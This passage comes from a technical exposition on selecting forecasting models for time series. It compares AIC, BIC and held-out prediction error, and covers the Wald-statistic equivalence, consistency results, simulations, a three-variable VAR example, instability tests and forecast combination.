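Picking one of the 20 at random would have given about 101. Every model has one coefficient, so BIC ranks them in the same order as AIC and picks the same useless predictor. BIC does better if the list also includes the model with no predictor. I estimate from the chi-squared distribution that AIC would still pick one of the 20 useless predictors about 97 per cent of the time, and BIC about 48 per cent.

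Hansen shows the effect on 131 American macroeconomic series. His benchmark, estimated on data from 1960 to 1994, forecasts each series a year ahead from its current value and one factor common to all the series. He then searched 260 other predictors for the one that most improved the fit. For unemployment, the best addition cut the mean squared residual from 1.02 to 0.55, but raised the error on later data from 0.26 to 0.56. The extra predictor increased the error on later data for seven of nine headline series.

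BIC would have strongly favored the unemployment model. With about 400 monthly observations, the fit improved by roughly 250 points against a penalty of 6, although overlapping twelve-month errors exaggerate the improvement. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because the benchmark's error fell by three quarters between the two periods, which suggests that the economy also changed.

BIC's heavier penalty on extra parameters did help in one VAR example. Hansen modelled five American interest rates, using one to twelve lags and zero to five long-run relationships. He estimated every version on the odd months and scored it on the even ones, then did the reverse. Both times the version with two lags and five relationships scored best. AIC chose ten lags both times and scored 219 and 154 log-likelihood points below the best. BIC chose two lags and then one, and scored 64 and 30 points below.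 Because the scored months fell between the months used for estimation, this tests overfitting more than forecasting.

### What the held-out gain consists of

For nested regressions, the held-out comparison turns out to be a full-sample comparison with something subtracted. The Wald statistic $W_n$ measures how much $q$ extra terms improve the fit over $n$ observations. With constant shock variance, it is the fall in the sum of squared residuals divided by the estimated shock variance. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, prove that if the first forecast origin is at observation $n_0$, then in large samples

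$$\frac{\sum_{t=n_0+1}^{n}\left(e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2\right)}{\hat\sigma^2} \;\approx\; W_n - W_{n_0} - q\log\frac{n}{n_0},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the forecast errors of the small and large models. The left side is the large model's held-out gain, in units of the shock variance. On the right are the evidence for the extra terms in the whole sample, minus the evidence already present in the first part, minus the accumulated cost of estimating them. The logarithm arises as it does in BIC's penalty, by adding up a cost of about $q/t$ at each origin.

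The theorem covers least-squares regressions with expanding estimation, so it applies to one equation of a VAR at a time. The first part must be a fixed share of the sample, greater than 0 and less than 1, and the predictors' variances and covariances must stabilize over time. The simple factor $q$ also requires one-step forecasts and shocks of constant variance. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of the formula ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, even with as few as 34 forecasts.

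Suppose the forecaster adds lagged investment and income to the consumption equation, so that $q = 2$, and the Wald statistic over 200 quarters is 9. The held-out gain from quarter 120 then depends on when the evidence arrived:

| Wald statistic, first 120 quarters | Wald statistic, all 200 | Held-out gain | Change in MSPE, as share of shock variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.0 | −8.7% |
| 5 | 9 | 3.0 | −3.7% |
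| 9 | 9 | −1.0 | +1.3% |

In every row, AIC picks the larger model and BIC the smaller, because the Wald statistic is above AIC's threshold of $2q$, or 4, and below BIC's threshold of $q\log n$, or 10.6. The held-out ranking changes between the second row and the third.

Whether it should change depends on whether the coefficients are stable. If they are, the total of 9 contains all the information about them, and when it accumulated is a matter of chance. The same large-sample theory implies that the first 120 quarters would have a Wald statistic of 6.2 on average, for a held-out gain of 1.8, but chance variation around that average would make the larger model lose about one time in four. This is the clearest case of Diebold's complaint about wasted data. If the coefficients have changed, the date matters a lot, since evidence that stopped accumulating at quarter 120 may no longer describe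 the economy.

Hansen and Timmermann conclude that subtracting the first Wald statistic reduces the test's power, and they seriously question using held-out errors to test whether extra coefficients are zero. Starting the evaluation three quarters of the way through the sample instead of one quarter loses as much power as discarding 42 per cent of the data. They still consider held-out comparisons useful for measuring how much estimation error worsens forecasts and for reducing spurious findings when there are many models.

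### How the starting date makes held-out error resemble AIC or BIC

BIC selects the larger model when $W_n$ exceeds $q\log n$. The held-out ranking selects it when $W_n$ exceeds $W_{n_0} + q\log(n/n_0)$. If forecasting starts very early, $W_{n_0}$ and $q\log n_0$ are small compared with $q\log n$ in a long sample, so the two rules nearly coincide. This argument is only heuristic, because the theorem does not cover the case where $n_0$ becomes a negligible share of the sample, and estimates from the first few observations are erratic.

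The same kind of calculation gives a rough threshold for any starting date. With stable coefficients, the average held-out gain for a given $W_n$ is positive when $W_n$ per extra term exceeds

$$1 + \frac{\log(n/n_0)}{1 - n_0/n}.$$

| Rule, with 200 quarters | Wald statistic needed per extra term |
|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 |
| Held-out error, first origin at 180 | 2.1 |
| Held-out error, first origin at 120 | 2.3 |
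| Held-out error, first origin at 60 | 2.7 |
| Held-out error, first origin at 20 | 3.6 |
| BIC | 5.3 |

A held-out ranking with a conventional split is therefore much closer to AIC than to BIC, with extra noise from the split. The noise has a cost. For the two extra terms in the consumption equation, large-sample theory gives the following chances that each rule picks the larger model:

| True effect of the extra terms | Held-out error from quarter 120 | AIC | BIC |
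|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Reduces error variance by 4% of shock variance | 70% | 85% | 40% |

In the second row the larger model forecasts better, because its extra terms reduce the error by 4 per cent and estimating them adds only 1 per cent. In both rows, AIC picks the better forecaster more often than the held-out ranking does. BIC almost never selects useless terms, but it leaves out useful ones more than half the time.

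### The theorems and their conditions

More data does not close the gap between these rules. If the first origin stays at a fixed share of the sample, the held-out threshold stays constant and the chance of picking useless terms never falls to zero. If the first origin stays at quarter 20 while the sample grows, the threshold rises with $\log n$, as BIC's does.

Hemerly and Davis (1989), in *Strong Consistency of the PLS Criterion for Order Determination of Autoregressive Processes*, proved that choosing the lag length with the lowest accumulated prediction error eventually finds the true one, if the series follows an autoregression with a finite number of lags and there is an upper limit on the lags considered. Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, gave conditions under which the method is consistent in a broad class of regressions, meaning that the probability of selecting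 the true model tends to one. The forecasts have to cover essentially the whole sample, except the few observations needed to start estimation. Wei also studied when the method is equivalent to BIC in large samples, for models whose long-run averages settle down. He proposed another criterion because accumulated prediction errors cause difficulties in finite samples.

Most applied work holds out a fixed share of the sample. Inoue and Kilian (2003), in *On the selection of forecasting models*, show that under standard assumptions this method has a positive probability of picking a model that is too large, however long the sample, and so leads to larger forecast errors than necessary. In a stationary setting, suitable information criteria find the best approximating model among the candidates even if none is true. If the models ignore structural change, either method may choose a model with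 a higher mean squared prediction error than the best candidate.

In *Consistent Model Selection*, Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013) measured the problem with simulations based on American inflation. The small model forecasts the change in inflation from its last two values, and the large one adds four lags of capacity utilisation, the share of factory capacity in use. For the held-out comparisons, they estimated both models on rolling windows of a fixed share of the sample. The table shows how often each rule chose the right model.

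| Rule | Small model true, 100 observations | Small model true, 250 | Large model true, 100 | Large model true, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 99% | 100% | 66% | 98% |
| Held-out, window 20% of sample | 100% | 99% | 23% | 91% |
| Held-out, window 50% of sample | 75% | 74% | 81% | 98% |
| Held-out, window 80% of sample | 34% | 37% | 85% | 94% |

With a window of half the sample and 1,000 observations, the held-out error rule still chose the small model only 74 per cent of the time when that model was true. With 100 observations, it chose the large model more often than BIC did when the large model was true. These rates measure how often each method finds the true model, which does not necessarily forecast best with only 100 observations.

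Inoue and colleagues also prove that a rolling-window comparison is consistent if the window grows at least as fast as the square root of the sample size $T$ but more slowly than $T$ itself. The larger model must also be correctly specified, so that its errors are unpredictable. The comparison remains consistent when coefficients drift smoothly, provided the window grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. BIC can fail when coefficients drift. For example, if a series has a mean that rises steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 over the sample, a single constant fitted to all the data is close to zero. BIC therefore selects the model without a constant, which forecasts zero even though the mean has reached 0.5. The rolling comparison favours a constant estimated on recent data, which follows the drift.

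The authors warn that their slowly growing window is meant for choosing the model, and that if the coefficients are stable, the forecast itself should use all the data. The window may also be hard to use in practice. The theorem concerns only rates of growth, but the square root of 200 is about 14 and $200^{2/3}$ is about 34, and windows of roughly that size are far too short for a VAR(4) with 13 coefficients per equation.

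### Why no rule has both virtues

BIC is consistent and AIC is efficient. Consistency matters most if one of the candidates is the true process. Efficiency, in Diebold's account, matters when the true process is not among the candidates and the list of candidates grows with the sample. In large samples, the model chosen by an efficient rule then does as well as the best available approximation. Diebold considers consistency less compelling because the true process is surely never on the list.

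Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent rule can match AIC by the minimax standard, which judges a rule by its worst-case performance over all the possible truths. AIC's worst-case error in estimating a regression function shrinks at the fastest possible rate as the sample grows, while that of any consistent rule shrinks more slowly. Averaging the models with Bayesian weights does not avoid the problem.

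BIC can forecast poorly when a coefficient is real but small, as a case with one extra coefficient shows. A consistent rule must exclude a useless coefficient with probability approaching one as the sample grows, so its threshold for including a coefficient must keep rising. BIC's threshold is $\log n$. If the true effect is about large enough to reach it, BIC leaves the coefficient out roughly half the time. With 200 observations, leaving it out raises the expected squared forecast error by about 2.6 per cent of the shock variance, while estimating it adds 0.5 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. With 10,000 observations both increases are tiny, but the ratio is 9.2, and it grows without limit. AIC's threshold stays at 2, so its ratio stays bounded, but it keeps letting in useless coefficients.

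Using held-out error doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because the date the held-out forecasts start determines which side of it the ranking falls on. For VARs of economic data, where no candidate is likely to be exactly true, the theory supports AIC more than BIC. But the theory doesn't establish how large a sample must be before it applies, and AIC can do badly when the list includes many large models, as it did with Hansen's interest rates.

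### Simulations at realistic sample sizes

Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, compared such rules on artificial series of realistic length. In one design, they simulated 48 processes with two lags of the series and two lags of the shocks. The candidates were an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1), which has one lag of each, so in most cases neither was the true model. The plain held-out rule picked the model with the lower MSPE over the second half of the sample. A more cautious version picked the ARMA(1,1) only if it was also significantly better in a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5 per cent level. AIC was computed on the whole sample. The model each rule picked then forecast one further observation, in 1,000 samples per process.

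Averaged over the 48 processes, the mean squared errors of those forecasts were:

| Rule | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Always AR(2) | 1.189 | 1.201 |
| Always ARMA(1,1) | 1.502 | 1.492 |
| Plain held-out ranking | 1.191 | 1.195 |
| Held-out ranking plus significance test | 1.185 | 1.196 |
| AIC | 1.185 | 1.192 |

With 100 observations, both the significance test and AIC beat the plain ranking by about half a per cent. AIC had lower error for 35 of the processes and higher error for 8. With 200 observations, AIC's advantage shrank to 0.3 per cent and the significance test's disappeared. The test probably helped in the shorter samples because it favoured the AR(2), which was much safer in this design. With critical values from a bootstrap, the test did worse than the plain ranking, apparently because the bootstrap relied on a wrong model.

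Costantini and Kunst tested AIC, not BIC. In this design the two criteria always agree, because both candidates have two coefficients. The choice of criterion matters more in their comparison of an AR(1) with the larger ARMA(1,1). There the AR(1) often forecast better even when the ARMA(1,1) was the true model, because the extra coefficient was too small to be worth estimating. The plain held-out ranking and AIC both behaved like significance tests at roughly the 20 per cent level, but AIC better identified the samples in which the larger model would help. Adding a test with normal critical values made the choice too conservative.

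Two other designs resembled economic data. In one, the researchers simulated data from a three-variable VAR fitted to the British economy and forecast inflation with single-series models. With 100 observations, the mean squared error was 0.183 for the plain held-out ranking, 0.177 for AIC and 0.174 for always using an autoregression. With 200 observations, the errors were 0.191, 0.190 and 0.183 respectively. In the other design, American output growth switched between four regimes, which none of the candidate models could represent. AIC's error was 1.6 per cent higher than the plain ranking's with 100 observations and equal to it with 200.

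BIC would probably have done well in both of these designs, since it tends to choose smaller models than AIC does and the autoregressions had the lower average error, but this is a guess from the designs. The closest direct evidence Costantini and Kunst cite is from Inoue and Kilian, who found in simulations that models chosen by BIC forecast better than models chosen by a plain held-out ranking over large parts of the range of coefficients they studied.

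## What should one conclude when held-out error and BIC disagree?

A comparison produces held-out errors with standard errors, and a BIC for each model that allows one. When the two criteria disagree, the right conclusion depends on how far the lowest held-out error is below the others, and on whether the goal is to forecast or to learn which series affect which others and after how long.

### Agreement, a clear lead, a narrow lead and a missing BIC

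If one model has both the lowest held-out error and the lowest BIC, the forecaster should use it. The two measures aren't independent, because BIC covers all 200 quarters, including the 80 that supply the held-out errors, so a lucky run in those quarters improves both. Agreement is also good evidence that the model is the closest of the candidates to the true structure, but it can't reveal a variable that every candidate leaves out.

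Forecasters should normally use a model that has a worse BIC but a clear held-out lead, meaning a lead that remains significant after allowing for the number of models tried. The two results are compatible because BIC penalizes extra coefficients much more than forecasting requires and measures fit only one quarter ahead. Together, they suggest that some of the extra terms matter and many don't, so the best description of the structure may be a model that nobody has tried yet.

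If the lead is within noise, the model with the better BIC is the sensible choice for both readers. It is usually the smaller model, which is easier to estimate and less likely to fail. Some gaps are too small to matter even if they are real. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* compares lag lengths for the daily variances of stocks. With seven series, BIC chose four lags and AIC eight, and their errors on the last fifth of the data were 0.497 and 0.493. With 16 series, BIC chose two lags and AIC seven, and the errors were 0.504 and 0.485. That gap of nearly 4 per cent is harder to judge because the paper gives no standard errors. The seven-lag model needs roughly 1,800 coefficients and the two-lag model about 500.

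Sometimes one candidate has no usable BIC, as with a neural network, a pretrained model or a survey of forecasters. Held-out error is then the only measure that covers every candidate, unless they all produce densities, in which case held-out log-likelihood does too. If the model without a BIC wins clearly, that is enough to justify using it for forecasts. A narrow win is weaker evidence than usual because there is no full-sample check on it, so choosing among the other models by BIC seems safer. If the goal is to learn about structure, a neural network's clear win shows that the VARs miss something predictable, but not what it is.

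### The three-series case

Suppose the three models of investment, income and consumption growth gave these results. The MSPEs are relative to the separate AR(1)s, and each has a standard error of 0.04.

| Model | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | BIC against AR(1)s | AIC against AR(1)s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AR(1)s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| VAR(1) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −6 | −26 |
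| VAR(4) | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.10 | +57 | −52 |

1. Compare the gaps with the noise. One quarter ahead, the VAR(4) leads the VAR(1) by 0.02. If the difference between the two VARs also has a standard error of 0.04, that is half a standard error. Eight quarters ahead the VAR(4) is behind by 0.10, or 2.5 standard errors.
2. Combine the horizons by the rule fixed beforehand. If that was the geometric mean, the VAR(1) scores 0.973 and the VAR(4) 1.014.
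3. Look at BIC. It is lowest for the VAR(1), by 6 against the AR(1)s, which means odds of about 20 to 1, and by 63 against the VAR(4).
4. Account for AIC, which favours the VAR(4) by 26. AIC estimates accuracy one quarter ahead, where the VAR(4) does have the lowest error. It gives no information about the other two columns.
5. Check the winner against the benchmark. The VAR(1)'s leads of 0.05 and 0.03 are within noise, but AIC and BIC both favour it over the AR(1)s, and it is no worse at eight quarters.

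The forecaster should choose the VAR(1).

The one-quarter results, AIC and BIC conflict less than they seem to. Adding 27 coefficients to the VAR(1) raises AIC's penalty by 54 points, but AIC still improves by 26, so the fit improved by 80 points, or about 3 per coefficient. That is above AIC's threshold of 2 and below BIC's of 5.3. Under the large-sample theory that relates held-out gains to full-sample fit, this improvement implies that the VAR(4)'s one-quarter error should be lower than the VAR(1)'s by about 3 per cent of the shock variance, if the coefficients are stable. The table shows a reduction of about 2 per cent.

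A reader interested in structure should not conclude that the longer lags are all useless, because an improvement of 80 points would then occur in fewer than one sample in a million. More likely, a few of the 27 coefficients matter and the rest are close to zero. If four of them supplied half of the improvement, adding only those four to the VAR(1) would lower its BIC by about 19. But a search for the useful coefficients can also select some that fit well by chance, so a forecaster would have to do it on data from before the test period.

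Changing one number at a time shows what the choice rests on:

- If the VAR(4)'s figure at eight quarters were 0.90 instead of 1.10, it would lead there by 2.5 standard errors, and its geometric mean would be 0.949. It would then be the better choice for forecasting, even with the same BIC.
- If the standard errors were 0.01, the VAR(4)'s one-quarter lead would be about two standard errors. The forecaster could use it for the next quarter and the VAR(1) for everything later.
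- If the VAR(4)'s one-quarter figure were 0.80, its lead would be far larger than its full-sample fit implies. Before believing it, the forecaster should check whether a few unusual quarters produced it or the coefficients have changed.
- If the VAR(1)'s BIC were 6 above the AR(1)s' instead of 6 below, AIC would still favour it by 14, and a forecaster could reasonably keep it. The evidence that the series affect one another would be more ambiguous. A likelihood-ratio test would reject the absence of any effect with a p-value of about 0.0002, while BIC would favour it by 20 to 1.
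- If the VAR(4)'s BIC were 57 below the AR(1)s', the fit would imply a one-quarter lead over the VAR(1) of roughly a fifth of the shock variance. With a measured lead of only 2 per cent, the longer lags probably helped before quarter 120 and stopped helping afterwards, so the VAR(1) would remain the better choice.

### Criteria for longer horizons

AIC and BIC can miss model flaws that matter only at longer horizons, but some other criteria use the full sample to estimate error at the horizon of interest.

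Hsu, Ing and Tong, in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series Models*, start from a direct regression of the outcome $h$ periods ahead on a set of predictors $x_t$. They prove that in large samples its MSPE is approximately

$$\text{MI}_h + \frac{\text{VI}_h}{n}, \qquad \text{VI}_h = \text{trace}(R^{-1}C_{h,0}) + 2\sum_{s=1}^{h-1}\text{trace}(R^{-1}C_{h,s}).$$

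The misspecification index $\text{MI}_h$ is the MSPE with the best possible coefficients, so it includes noise and the error from a wrong model. The variability index $\text{VI}_h$ determines the estimation error. Here $R$ is the average of $x_t x_t'$, and $C_{h,s}$ is the average of $x_t x_{t+s}'$ multiplied by the regression errors at $t$ and $t+s$. The sum is needed because errors up to $h-1$ periods apart overlap. For a correct one-step regression with constant shock variance, $\text{VI}_1$ is the number of coefficients times that variance. At longer horizons, two models with the same number of coefficients can have different variability. The formula holds whether or not the model is correct, because the extra term that a wrong model adds cancels.

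Their misspecification-resistant information criterion (MRIC) estimates both parts from the data and adds them with a heavier weight on the second:

$$\text{MRIC}_h = \widehat{\text{MI}}_h + \frac{\alpha_n}{n}\,\widehat{\text{VI}}_h .$$

The weight $\alpha_n$ must grow faster than $\sqrt n$ but more slowly than $n$. The estimate of $\text{MI}_h$ has random error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so with a lighter penalty, that error could determine the choice between models with the same true $\text{MI}_h$. In large samples the criterion picks the model with the lowest $\text{MI}_h$ and breaks ties by the lowest $\text{VI}_h$, even if none of the candidates is the true model. According to Hsu and colleagues, neither AIC nor BIC does this for a fixed list of models.

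The penalty weight is a serious problem in short samples. Díaz Rubio, Giannerini and Goracci (2022), in *A multivariate extension of the Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion*, set it to $\alpha_n = n^{0.85}$, which is about 90 for 200 observations. Each coefficient in a correctly specified one-quarter-ahead regression then has to reduce the error by about 45 per cent of the shock variance, 17 times what BIC requires. The criterion would therefore almost never add a lag to a quarterly macroeconomic model.

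Their extension handles several outcome series at once. $\text{MI}_h$ and $\text{VI}_h$ become matrices, and the criterion adds their norms, which measure each matrix by its effect on the most affected combination of series. Like the trace, this sum depends on the units. The theory covers only a single predictor shared by all the series, so it doesn't yet apply to comparing a VAR(1) with a VAR(4).

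Díaz Rubio and colleagues tested the new criterion on two simulated series that depend on the previous value of a third. They compared two models for forecasting two steps ahead, a regression on that third series that omitted one useful lag and a regression on an unrelated series. With 100 observations, the new criterion chose the useful predictor in 72 to 86 per cent of samples, and AIC and BIC chose it in 49 to 56 per cent. The result for AIC and BIC is hard to accept, because both models have the same number of coefficients and the two criteria therefore pick whichever fits better. In the first of the paper's three designs, the useful predictor lowers the log-determinant of the two-step error covariance matrix by about 0.05, or about 50 points of AIC with 1,000 observations. AIC computed from those errors should be right almost every time, but the reported rate is 66 per cent.

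González-Casasús and Schorfheide propose a criterion that is more practical for VARs. For each horizon it takes the in-sample $h$-step errors and adds a correction for overfitting:

$$\text{PC}_h = T\,\text{trace}(W\,\text{MSE}_h) + 2\,\hat c_h .$$

$\text{MSE}_h$ is the matrix of average squared in-sample errors, $W$ holds the weights on the series, and $\hat c_h$ estimates how much the in-sample error understates the error on new data. For one-quarter forecasts by least squares, with the inverse of the shock covariance matrix as $W$, the correction is 2 per lag coefficient, as in AIC. At longer horizons, the forecaster computes the corrected error for iterated and direct forecasts, several lag lengths and several degrees of shrinkage, and picks the specification with the lowest value. In the three-series case, the forecaster could end up using four lags to forecast the next quarter and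 one lag to forecast two years ahead.

In simulations with samples of 250 and 500 quarters, the new criterion was compared with the usual Bayesian approach of picking one VAR by its marginal likelihood. When the VAR was correctly specified, the new criterion did slightly worse, and when it was misspecified, the new criterion gave substantially lower errors. Its estimates of forecast error are right on average, but in the paper's framework they stay noisy however long the sample is. A small difference in the criterion is therefore no more conclusive than a small difference in held-out error.

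Jouini (2015), in *Efficient Multistep Forecast Procedures for Multivariate Time Series*, also chooses the number of lags from an estimate of the $h$-step error matrix. In simulated VARs, this method gave lower $h$-step errors than the conventional criteria. From these simulations, he concludes that the literature overstates the accuracy of Schwarz's criterion (BIC).

### When the data have changed

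If BIC favours a larger model than held-out error does, unstable data are a likely cause. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* forecasts daily changes in New York City's COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths. On the first 80 per cent of 1,592 days, BIC chose 24 lags, AIC chose 30, the maximum allowed, and the paper's own squared-error criterion chose 8. On the remaining days, the 8-lag model had an error of 1.036, about 20 per cent below the 24-lag model's 1.301. A constant forecast equal to the test period's own average would have an error of roughly 1, so even the best VAR was not much use.

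The same paper simulates a possible cause. Three series follow a VAR with two lags, but their average level switches between two values after every tenth of the sample. With 5,000 observations, AIC and BIC selected the correct number of lags in none of 250 samples, and the problem got worse as the sample grew. Extra lags probably help the model follow the current level, so the fit keeps improving as lags are added.

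A plot of the cumulative loss differential, the running sum of the differences in squared error across forecast origins, shows when one model gained on another. A steady slope means a lasting advantage, a jump means much of the difference arose in a few quarters, and a change of direction means the better model changed. In the three-series case, the VAR(4)'s disadvantage of 0.10 at eight quarters adds up to 7.3 over 73 forecasts. If 5.0 of that arose in six quarters around a recession, the average disadvantage in the other 67 forecasts would be only about 0.03.

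Any such curve will wander by chance, so its turning points need a formal test. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed the fluctuation test for this. The forecaster takes a window of, say, 24 origins, averages the loss differentials in it and divides the average by its standard error. The window then moves forward one origin at a time, which gives a series of statistics:

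$$F_{t,m} = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j ,$$

where $m$ is the window length and $\hat\omega$ is the long-run standard deviation of the differentials. If the largest absolute value exceeds a critical value that allows for the search over dates, the test rejects equal accuracy at every date.

Rossi applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. A forecast of no change had an MSPE of 0.0245, and a model based on the difference between the two countries' interest rates had an MSPE of 0.0249. The difference is not significant in tests of average accuracy. In the fluctuation test, the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s, but not afterwards.

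The fluctuation test works best when relative accuracy changes gradually. For one large switch, Giacomini and Rossi offer a separate test that also estimates when the switch occurred. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests standard tests for a break in the average loss differential.

If the better model depends on conditions that come and go, a window will mix periods that favor different models. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, let the average difference in forecast loss depend on whether some variable is above a threshold estimated from the data. They compared forecasts of American stock returns from 1940 to 2017. Models with economic predictors were significantly worse than a simple average when the market was volatile and, for some predictors, slightly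 better when it was calm. The fluctuation test detected no difference between these models and the average.

Rossi warns against testing the coefficients for breaks instead of the loss differentials. Suppose consumption growth equals 0.5 times last quarter's oil price change plus a shock of variance 1. Leaving out the oil price change adds 0.25 times its variance to the MSPE. If that variance falls from 1 to 0.1, the oil model's advantage falls from 25 to 2.5 per cent of the shock variance, although the coefficient hasn't changed. Conversely, a coefficient can change without affecting relative accuracy if something else offsets the change. A forecaster should therefore test the loss differentials, and only someone who wants to know the structure needs to test the coefficients.

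If the models' ranking has reversed, neither the average MSPE nor BIC is much use for predicting which model will do best next quarter, because both average over conditions that may no longer hold. Re-estimating the models on a shorter window or combining their forecasts may help.

### How much weight to give BIC

When the aim is forecasting and the test period is reasonably long, held-out error should count for more than BIC, because BIC doesn't measure accuracy at the horizon the forecaster needs. A bad BIC is still a useful warning. If a forecaster has tried 50 models and the one with the lowest held-out error wins only narrowly and has one of the worst BICs, luck is a plausible explanation.

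The case for giving BIC more weight is strongest when the test period is short. If the three-series evaluation started at quarter 180, it would have 20 forecasts one quarter ahead and 13 eight quarters ahead. The standard errors would rise from 0.04 to about 0.08 at one quarter and 0.095 at eight. Even the VAR(4)'s disadvantage of 0.10 would be about one standard error, so every held-out gap in the table would be within noise, but the BICs would not change. *Forecast Evaluation Tests* (Smetanina, 2018) names low power and arbitrary dependence on the split as the two main problems of existing out-of-sample tests.

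The length of the whole sample also matters. In *Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab*, Costantini, Gunter and Kunst (2014) used AIC and BIC to choose lag lengths on simulated macroeconomic data. BIC typically led to better forecasts in the shortest samples, which started at 40 observations, and AIC did better with more than 80. So with 200 quarters and a short test period, AIC is probably better for forecasting the next quarter, and BIC for deciding which lags belong in the model.

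### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster who can't separate two models can average their forecasts. If the models have MSPEs $v_1$ and $v_2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an MSPE of

$$\frac{v_1 + v_2 + 2\rho\sqrt{v_1 v_2}}{4}.$$

Suppose the two VARs' errors have a correlation of 0.95. One quarter ahead, the average of their forecasts has a relative MSPE of 0.917, below the VAR(1)'s 0.95 and the VAR(4)'s 0.93. At eight quarters, the average has a relative MSPE of 1.023, worse than the VAR(1)'s 1.00. At this correlation, averaging beats the better model only if the other model's MSPE is no more than about 5 per cent higher. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about 11 per cent. Averaging is therefore useful when the two models are about equally accurate, but it is less accurate than the better model alone when the other is clearly worse.

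The forecaster could also weight each model in proportion to the inverse of its past MSPE, as Bates and Granger proposed in 1969. For the one-quarter results, this gives 32 per cent to the AR(1)s and 34 per cent to each VAR, which is almost the same as equal weights. Weights based on the model probabilities implied by BIC would reproduce the disagreement between the criteria, because they would give the VAR(1) 95 per cent and the VAR(4) practically nothing, while the same calculation with AIC would give the VAR(4) more than 99.9 per cent.

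Costantini and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts of output from four models: an autoregression, two VARs with two series each, and a VAR with common factors. They tried equal weights, Bates–Granger weights, and versions that first dropped any model whose forecasts added nothing significant to the others'. On simulated data, Bates–Granger weights beat equal weights, by less than 1 per cent one quarter ahead and by more at longer horizons. Dropping models helped in the larger samples.

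On American data from 1955 to 2013, every combination beat every individual model by a wide margin, and equal weights did best overall. At horizons beyond one quarter, the combinations that dropped models were significantly worse with 100 quarters of data. The paper's explanation is that dropping a model helps if it is poor, as some were in the simulations, but with the real data all four performed similarly and each contributed something. Equal weights therefore seem the best default for models that the data can't separate. But averaging a VAR(1) and a VAR(4) doesn't show how many lags matter.
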